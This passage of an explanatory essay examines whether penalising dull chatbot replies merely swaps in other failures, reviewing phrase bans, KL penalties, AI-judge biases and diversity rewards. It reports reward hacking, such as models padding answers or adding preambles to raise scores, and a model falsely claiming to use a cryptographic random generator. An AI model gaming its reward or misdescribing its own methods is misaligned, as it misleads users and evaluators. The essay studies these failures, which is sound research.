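Their own sampler waits until the whole phrase has appeared, then returns to its first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban, and draws again. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" is on the list, and s is 0.2. The word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005, and the sampler ignores any word less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one, so the model still writes "tapestry". A weak ban therefore allows a listed phrase when nothing else fits, which the similarity penalty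 on "I don't know" could not do.

The other two methods change the model itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected continuations, with no separate reward model. Paech and colleagues' final token preference optimisation (FTPO) also uses preferences, but adjusts only the choice of token where a banned phrase would begin. It favours several alternatives at once ("Nadia", "Freya" or "Isolde" for "Elara"), keeps the scores of all other tokens near their original values, and stops adjusting the alternatives' scores once they lead the rejected token's by a set margin.

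These results are for Gemma. The diversity score averages several measures of varied wording, including distinct-n, and is scaled so that the original model scores 100.

| Method | Phrases on the list | Listed phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
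| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

DPO removed fewer of the phrases than FTPO and did far more damage. Token banning did even more damage. Writing quality fell to 28 on the longest list, and the output was full of repetition, misspellings and incoherence. The sampler removed every listed phrase and slightly raised the quality score, but its backtracking cut generation speed by 69% to 96%.

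A penalty on stock phrases needn't ruin the prose, but its effect depends greatly on how it is applied and how strong it is. When Paech and colleagues disabled FTPO's stopping rule, the share of listed phrases removed rose from 85% to 98%, but the quality score fell from 68 to 20.

These encouraging results have two limitations. First, the suppression score counts only phrases on the list, so a model that dropped "Elara" and called every heroine "Freya" would still get a perfect score. The diversity score should catch some of this, and it hardly changed with FTPO, which is mildly reassuring. Paech and colleagues also mention an earlier benchmark in which models got around bans with small spelling changes or closely related words. Second, the quality scores came from AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers leave checking them against human readers to future work.

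### "Not X but Y"

Some stylistic habits are sentence constructions, which a list of words can't catch. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) studies one that many readers now associate with chatbots: "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." In classical rhetoric, going back to correct what one has just said is called epanorthosis, and Cicero used it deliberately.

Boggia counted emphatic corrections of this sort in human texts and in texts by three sizes of Claude. In speeches, the models used 33.5 per 10,000 words and people used 14.9, but in informal answers to questions, the models used 1.3 and people used 8.2. Encyclopedia articles and journalism showed no clear difference. The samples were small, and neither gap is statistically significant after a strict correction for the seven comparisons. The human speeches are also at least a century old. But if the pattern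 holds, a uniform penalty on the construction would improve the speeches and make the informal answers even less like human ones.

The counts are also prone to error. An Italian version of the detector was right about 82% of what it flagged in model text but only 17% of what it flagged in human text, where "not" and "but" were mostly used in ordinary ways. If the English version has the same fault, the human rates above are too high.

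Boggia then tried to reduce the construction in Italian, where people use it about 12 to 14 times per 10,000 words.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, arguments | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| Keep the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewrite the draft in a second pass | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| DPO on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain replies | 75.4 | 1.7 |

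The rows come from different models and prompts, so only the change within each row means much. DPO did poorly here too, because the model learned to rank its training pairs correctly but then used the construction more than before. Fine-tuning on plain replies nearly eliminated the construction, but Boggia was aiming for the human rate. Applying the fine-tuning at three-quarters strength lowered the rate in arguments to 12.3, almost exactly the human figure, but removed the construction from speeches entirely. At a quarter strength, the rate in promotional texts rose from 68.5 to 96.0.

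Boggia read the fine-tuned model's replies and found them coherent, but didn't measure whether they kept their content or what the model wrote in place of the missing corrections. Paech and colleagues also banned the construction in a small Qwen model. Their sampler matched the construction's pattern instead of particular words, and it removed every case.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that even a completely successful ban list can change the words of a reply without changing the judgment behind it. A chatbot that can't write "Great question!" can still agree with a mistaken user. Their review of evidence up to October 2026 also found few comparable measurements of such tics in the newest models. Users report both persistent annoyances and clearer prose.

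### Do AI judges like strange prose?

AI judges supply both training rewards and quality scores. If those judges favoured odd or ornate wording, they would reward models for it in training and then wrongly score the result as good.

The best controlled evidence concerns jargon. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite replies to add one feature at a time. For example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". A second rewrite removed the feature, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people then chose between the two versions in each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. On jargon, four reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, and they favoured the jargon much more often than people did.

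They disagreed just as often about vagueness, though. The reward models also tended to overrate replies that make many broad claims and no specific one, so a judge can evidently overrate both fancy and empty wording. A penalty on dull replies is meant to prevent something close to this vagueness.

The training data may be part of the cause. When only one of two replies contained jargon, the people who labelled the data chose that one 54.4% of the time, and the reward models seem to have magnified this slight preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model on extra pairs that marked the padded or jargon-filled version as worse. Its average disagreement with people across all five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

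The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes the most striking examples, which come from tests by Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich. Heilig started with a plain text about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He made it steadily stranger and asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate its literary quality out of 10. They gave high ratings to near-nonsense such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", even with their reasoning switched on. The article mentions no human ratings of the same sentences. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved, doubted that people are so different from the models.

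A judge's answer can also depend on a single word in the question. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, gave seven versions of two small open models a short story and a scrambled copy of it. Asked which was "better", all seven chose the real story at least 88% of the time. Asked which was "more creative", the two untrained base models still did well, but all five trained versions failed. Four of them mostly chose the text in the same position, whichever text it was. The fifth chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. The researchers think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text was any good. A designer who used that judge to reward creativity would again be rewarding scrambled text like "Robert my is name the."

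Training that made models' own writing more predictable barely changed their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. This was the main result, and the researchers had expected the preference to grow. The models' writing became more predictable by 7–9% per token in one family and about 24% in the other. But no trained version's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point on the "better" question, and the data rule out growth of more than about five points on all but the most extreme pairs.

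They also tried to produce good stories that were less predictable, and mostly failed. Telling the model to write something improbable had no measurable effect. Raising the randomness of sampling made the stories measurably less predictable, but one contradicted itself about whether a river existed, and in all four pairs they read blind, they preferred the ordinary version. A judge that gives surprising prose low scores may just be penalising incoherence.

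Other work suggests that AI judges don't favour strange writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2024 finding that AI judges, compared with people, overrate text that the judges can easily predict. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers rated stories by people and by AI about equally on most of 11 qualities, while an AI judge strongly favoured the AI stories without being told who had written them. Formatting also biases AI judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that four of five AI judges preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content in 73% to 97% of pairs. Two people who compared the same 30 pairs preferred the formatted text 57% of the time.

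Many models used as judges do little better than chance on finer questions of style. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts that were similar in length and free of obvious errors, where trained annotators had preferred one text in each pair. Ordinary reward models agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time and general-purpose AI judges 53.9%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best of three reward models that reason in writing before they choose reached 81.8% on the English pairs, but the other two got 57% and 63%. Because ungrammatical texts had been screened out, the test doesn't show whether these models would reward nonsense. *LitBench* (2025) had more encouraging results, with the strongest general-purpose judges coming close to models trained specifically to predict which stories people had upvoted.

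Human readers also disagree with each other about good prose. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had writers from graduate creative-writing programmes compete with AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human version 82.7% of the time when the models worked from instructions and examples, but preferred the AI version 62% of the time after the models had trained on an author's complete works. Lay readers preferred the AI writing in both cases, so a reward learned from their votes would have favoured the AI prose written from instructions and examples, which the experts mostly rejected.

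## Whether one failure must replace another

The case against dull-reply penalties is that they only trade one failure for another. It rests on three premises.

1. Any computable score of dullness captures only part of what makes a conversation good.
2. Training can reach replies that score well and are bad in some other way.
3. Nothing else in the objective outweighs the penalty on those replies.

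If all three premises are true, a strong enough penalty will replace dull replies with bad replies of another kind. To keep the penalty without this result, a designer has to make at least one premise false, and researchers have tried this with each.

### Human feedback instead of a list of phrases

A list of eight dull phrases leaves out nearly everything people want from a conversation, so an obvious remedy is to base the reward on people's reactions. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put over 40 chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of a person's message and a chatbot's reply. They then computed rewards from how positive a person's words were, whether their mood improved, how much they typed, how long they stayed and how often they wrote "ha".

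Two more rewards depended on the chatbot's own turn. One was for staying close in meaning to the person's message, and the other was for asking questions, with 0.5 for a question word and 0.5 for a question mark.

The researchers compared the rewards by training a separate chatbot on each, always with a KL penalty. Crowdworkers talked to each chatbot for at least three turns and rated it on a 7-point scale. These are six of the eight results.

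| Reward | Quality | Fluency | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 2.47 | 4.05 | 2.42 |
| Asking questions | 2.29 | 4.31 | 2.20 |
| Conversation length | 2.20 | 3.61 | 2.25 |
| Upvotes and downvotes | 2.14 | 3.47 | 2.07 |
| Laughter | 1.96 | 3.56 | 1.93 |
| Similarity in meaning | 1.93 | 3.50 | 2.11 |

Each quality rating is uncertain by 0.3 to 0.4, so the ranking could easily be wrong. Still, training on people's direct votes did no better than training on a crude hand-written reward for asking questions. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to how rarely people voted.

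Human feedback covers more than a phrase list, but it's still a proxy. A user may type a lot because the chatbot has confused them, and a network trained on people's choices can pick up their liking for jargon. The first premise therefore still holds. But a score that leaves things out can still improve the conversation if training never exploits what's missing.

### The KL penalty

A KL penalty works against the second premise by making it expensive to move far from the starting model. Training maximises

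average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(T) log [π(T) / π₀(T)], summed over all replies T

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives:

π(T) = π₀(T) × exp(r(T)/β) / Z

r(T) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same calculation as in the earlier example with "Marmalade", where the strength of optimisation was 1/β. Of the four strengths in that table, the one with the best average quality corresponds to a β of 0.1. With a β of 0.02, "Marmalade" became the usual reply.

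The KL penalty is much larger for switching to nonsense than for dropping dull replies. Suppose the starting model gives dull replies 32% of the time. Removing them all and scaling up the rest produces a divergence of −log 0.68, or 0.39. Always giving one nonsense reply that originally had a one-in-a-million probability produces a divergence of 13.8. So a designer can often choose a β that allows the first change and prevents the second.

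This works less well if the starting model rarely gives any other reply. If it answers some message with "I don't know" 99.9% of the time, removing that reply produces a divergence of 6.9 and leaves only the replies that made up the other 0.1%. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about planning tasks, where a KL penalty preserves the variety of a capable starting model but can limit how much a weak one improves.

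The penalty also does little to prevent bad replies that are already likely under the starting model. "What's yours?" is an ordinary thing to say, so making it more common adds little to the penalty. A KL penalty is therefore likely to prevent unnatural language better than it prevents evasion.

### What happened with and without it

Jaques and colleagues tested the penalty on chatbots trained with all seven of their automatic rewards, weighted nearly equally. The chatbots learned only from the recorded conversations, without trying out new replies. Training used Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward for each of the 20,000 words that could come next.

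Without the KL penalty, the chatbot asked a question and used all 30 permitted tokens in every turn. When somebody wrote "hey, what's up?", its reply began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting" and rambled on. With the penalty, the reply to the same greeting began "i'm not sure, but i'm glad to see you".

| Training | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
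| No KL penalty | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 2.58 |
| KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 2.38 | 2.56 |
| KL penalty, more cautious estimates of future reward | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 2.31 | 3.47 |

The chatbots with a KL penalty had higher total ratings than those without, and the difference was statistically significant. Their language was plausible but had become cheerful and polite, presumably because remarks of that kind had drawn friendly responses in the recorded conversations. The researchers hadn't planned this, but they noticed it afterwards and wrote lists of phrases such as "happy for you" and "you're not alone" to measure it.

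Relentless cheerfulness is a much milder fault than rambling, but it is a new habit that the reward encouraged. Some of the cheerful replies are also generic. In the printed conversation, the chatbot answers a compliment with "that's really nice to me", which would suit almost any compliment.

According to a footnote in the paper, the chatbots trained with rewards drew more positive reactions than the model they started from, but people didn't rate the quality of their conversation any higher. The KL penalty had stopped the training from making the chatbots worse.

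It's also unclear how much of that damage came from the reward. None of the seven rewards counts the chatbot's own words, so none directly rewarded 30-token turns. Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of replies it has no data about, and it can't detect the error if the chatbot can't try those replies. The KL penalty keeps the chatbot near replies it has data for, so part of its benefit here came from correcting a fault in the optimiser. Methods that sample new replies during training can detect such errors.

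### Rare replies with enormous scores

Because KL divergence is an average over replies, it can stay small even when the probability of an extremely rare reply changes greatly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely for this reason if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does for financial returns but not for people's heights. With a heavy-tailed reward, however small a divergence the designer allows, some policy within that limit has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward.

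In this example with invented numbers, the starting model's chance of producing a reply that wrongly scores t or more is 1/t², a heavy tail. A new policy produces such replies a fraction 10/t of the time, which contributes at least 10 points to its average reward. The last column shows the divergence if the starting model's chance were instead e^(−t), a light tail.

| Score of the faulty replies (t) | How often the new policy gives them | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
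|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the way to gain 10 points that changes the model least is to make an enormous error very occasionally. In the bottom row, 99,999 replies out of 100,000 are what the starting model would have said. If that model was dull, the new one is equally dull apart from the rare absurd reply, so the penalty hasn't removed the original failure.

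The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no maximum, the best policy's true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Under those conditions, strongly optimising an imperfect score improves the conversation. But a dull-reply penalty is unlikely to meet the independence condition. Scrambling a sentence makes it both less common and worse, so the error in a commonness score depends on quality.

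To check real reward models, the researchers scored 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normal, so their tails looked light. The researchers also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 for a gain of about 0.02. The search covered a tiny share of possible strings, and later reward models may behave differently.

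Heavy tails are probably not the main danger for dull-reply penalties, since a reward with an upper limit can't have a heavy tail. Rescaled word rarity and similarity to a list never exceed 1. Ease of answering has no upper limit in principle, but it is a logarithm, so it grows very slowly. Where a heavy tail is a real possibility, designers could replace KL with a Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in a reply's probability. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of rewards, limiting this divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise.

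A KL penalty can also fail because it is too weak. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes training models on rewards that need no outside check on the models' answers. For one small model, a KL penalty with a β of 0.005 delayed the collapse of training but didn't prevent it. The researchers tested only that value and no penalty, so a stronger penalty might have worked.

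Besides keeping a policy close to its starting model, training can steer it towards flat regions, where the objective is less sensitive to small changes in the policy's weights. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that reward models are more accurate in these regions. In a range of experiments, steering towards them worked better than a KL penalty, and it stopped models from exploiting an AI judge on mathematics problems.

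### Early stopping

Ending training sooner can also keep it from reaching bad replies. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop, which the earlier example of the walker and the fence can illustrate.

The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true goal. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the gain in the open field. The walker's instructions point east-north-east, 67.5° away from the true goal of north, so the threshold is 0.92. Each step gains 1 in the open but only 0.38 along the fence, so the walker stops at the fence. If the walker knew that the true goal was within 20° of the instructions, the threshold would be 0.34. The walker could then safely follow the fence, because it couldn't lead away from any goal within that range.

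In small simulated environments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst goal consistent with θ, and the true goal is usually less adverse. Nobody has a reliable value of θ for good conversation, and the exact calculation is impractical in large environments.

A chatbot designer could use a rougher version by having people rate samples at intervals and stopping training when the ratings fall. That works if the conversation improves before it gets worse. The legal-reasoning model from October 2026 gave worse answers from the first measurement, so this method could only have shown that the training should never have started.

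### Coherence terms and target ranges

The third premise is about the rest of the objective. Adding a coherence term, as in 2016, rewards the model for staying on topic, but because the terms are added together, a large gain in another term can outweigh a loss of coherence. Jaques and colleagues included a reward for similarity in meaning, and without a KL penalty their chatbot still wrote "where did you say to me?" The chatbot trained on that reward alone had the lowest quality rating.

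A designer can stop rewarding specificity once a reply has enough of it. In the experiments by See and colleagues, the most engaging setting for word rarity was about 0.21, which matched human conversation. A reward of −|rarity − 0.21| would be highest at that value, so "Marmalade", one of the best replies when rarity alone is rewarded, would become one of the worst. "Robert my is name" would still score the same as "My name is Robert", because the two contain the same words. A target therefore removes the incentive for extremes, but something else has to rule out nonsense made of ordinary words.

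The simplest target is a pass mark, where the chatbot draws replies from its starting model and keeps only those that are specific enough. If half of them pass, no reply can become more than twice as likely as before, so nonsense that used to appear once in 10,000 replies now appears at most twice in that many. If only one reply in 1,000 passes, the same nonsense could make up a tenth of the output. A "strong" penalty in the original argument can therefore be roughly defined as one that rejects so much of what the model would normally say that rare faults can become common.

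### Rewarding variety only in good replies

Recent work on language models combines quality and variety in a single reward, where variety means how much a model's replies to the same message differ from each other. This aim is slightly different from penalising dull replies, because a model can repeat one excellent answer or evade the question in a new way each time.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, reward each reply by multiplying its quality by its diversity. Their method, DARLING, samples eight replies to each message and uses a trained classifier to judge which of them mean the same thing. A reply's diversity is the share of the other seven that differ from it in meaning. Here are their results for two sizes of Llama, compared with training on quality alone.

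| Model | Training | Win rate | Creative writing (Elo) | Distinct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| | Quality only | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| | DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70 billion parameters | None | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| | Quality only | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

By these measures, rewarding variety also improved quality. AI judges decided the win rates and the creative-writing scores, so the judges could have missed the same flaws as the reward. In a separate experiment on competition mathematics, where a program checked the answers, DARLING also raised the share of correct first attempts, from 23.4% to 26.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model. On a set of difficult prompts, however, the smaller Llama won fewer comparisons after DARLING (31.1%) than after training on quality alone (33.9%), though the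 margins of error overlap.

The sample replies contain a fault that these scores could easily miss. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the original 70-billion-parameter model said 53 all four times. The DARLING version said 53, 73, 67 and 53, and in three of the four replies it claimed to have used a "cryptographically strong pseudorandom number generator", though nothing in the described set-up gave it one. Its replies are less dull but also less honest. Four samples are too few to show how common such false claims are.

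Multiplication doesn't always favour the best reply, either. Suppose seven of eight replies to "What is your name?" are "Robert", with a quality of 1, and the eighth is "Blue!", with a quality of 0.3. Each "Robert" scores 1 × 1/7, or about 0.14, while "Blue!" scores 0.3 × 1, or 0.3. A gate would prevent this by rewarding variety only if a reply's quality is above, say, 0.5.

The gate also has to examine the whole reply. When Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that no other reply contained, a mathematics model often raised the count by adding irrelevant text. After one correct answer it added reflections on its own work, including "I'd probably number the walls or something." The quality reward depended only on the final answer, so the padding didn't lower it. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse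 High-Quality Responses*, also encountered reward hacking when they combined a reward for variety with one based only on correctness, and they switched to a reward model for quality.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) compares several ways of rewarding diversity. Giving the reward for all answers, or only for wrong ones, severely lowered test results, and the answers became extremely long because length increased the reward. Giving it only for correct answers largely avoided both problems.

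### A strong reward, with and without a gate

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tests the third premise most directly, using a method it introduces called MoDA. The model, Qwen3-8B, answers each message in six numbered roles ("You are role 1", and so on). A reward model scores each answer, which earns a diversity reward only if its score passes a threshold based on five answers from the original model. The diversity reward depends on how far the answer is in meaning from the nearest of the other five roles' answers, so one eccentric reply can't make the rest look varied. MoDA also penalises excessive length, switching language and faulty formatting.

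The researchers compared this with adding quality and diversity together. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests, with the numbered roles switched on, and diversity is the average distance in meaning between replies to open-ended prompts.

| Reward | Weight on diversity | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (roles only) | – | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 0 | 61.8% | 0.131 |
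| Sum | 1 | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum | 10 | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum | 100 | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Diversity only | – | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Gated | 100 | 71.6% | 0.257 |

When the reward is a plain sum of quality and diversity, too much weight on diversity produces almost exactly the failure that critics of penalties would predict. At a weight of 10, the replies were extremely diverse and nearly always wrong. MoDA's training settings include a small KL penalty, but if these variants used it too, it didn't prevent the failure. At a weight of 1, the sum improved both accuracy and diversity. This fits the results for DARLING, where adding quality and diversity on a common scale did almost as well as multiplying them.

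The gate made a weight of 100 safe. Its advantage over a well-chosen sum was modest, at 3.6 percentage points of accuracy and 0.05 of diversity. Its main benefit is that a designer who sets the weight much too high no longer ruins the model.

The gate depends on the accuracy of its reward model. MoDA's reward model gives long answers higher scores, and when the researchers trained a different model, GLM-4-9B, it began adding pointless preambles such as "As a model". Removing them raised its quality score on one benchmark from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the original model's 4.14. Qwen3-8B's score on that benchmark also fell, from 4.90 to 3.39, when it reasoned before answering, as its replies became far more varied. Without reasoning, its score rose from 4.58 to 5.47.

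DARLING did less well in a test reported in the same paper. Training Qwen3-8B with DARLING on MoDA's data lowered the model's average accuracy from 62.9% to 57.9%, and training it on data like DARLING's own made almost no difference. Researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, but the results suggest that DARLING's gains depend on the model and the data.

### Which premises hold, and how to detect a swap

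Every dull-reply penalty misses some of what people want from a conversation, because no program can compute all of it. Some bad replies will always score well. Whether training makes them common depends on how strongly it penalises dullness and how likely they were before training, so they become common mainly under strong penalties. A KL penalty, which limits how far training moves the model from its original behaviour, keeps nonsense rare more easily than it prevents fluent evasions.

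Whether the third premise holds depends on the design. In a sum, it holds once the penalty's weight is high enough. With a gate, even a very high weight can be safe, provided the quality test detects the replacement fault. This condition is hard to meet for truthfulness, where it may be necessary to reward correct answers and penalise wrong ones to keep a model from guessing.

Penalising dull replies doesn't inevitably replace one failure with another, so a designer has to measure whether it has. The best way is to compare a model trained without the penalty with otherwise identical models trained with it at several strengths, using the same messages for each.

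| Possible replacement | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Unnatural language | Human ratings of fluency and sense, kept separate from interest |
| Evasion | The share of questions whose answer a reader can find in the reply |
| Unfounded answers | Wrong answers and abstentions, counted separately, including on questions the model can't know the answer to |
| New stock phrases | Phrases whose frequency has risen most, and replies that recur after unrelated messages |

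Designers should also have people count dull replies without using the penalty's list of phrases, since the model may have switched to empty phrases that aren't on it. The most useful single figure is the share of replies with at least one serious fault, including dullness. If dull replies fall from 30% to 5% but that share stays at 35%, the penalty has only replaced one failure with another. If the share falls to 12%, the penalty has helped, even if some of the remaining faults are new.

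A designer would need to read about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 replies, but most papers print only a handful.
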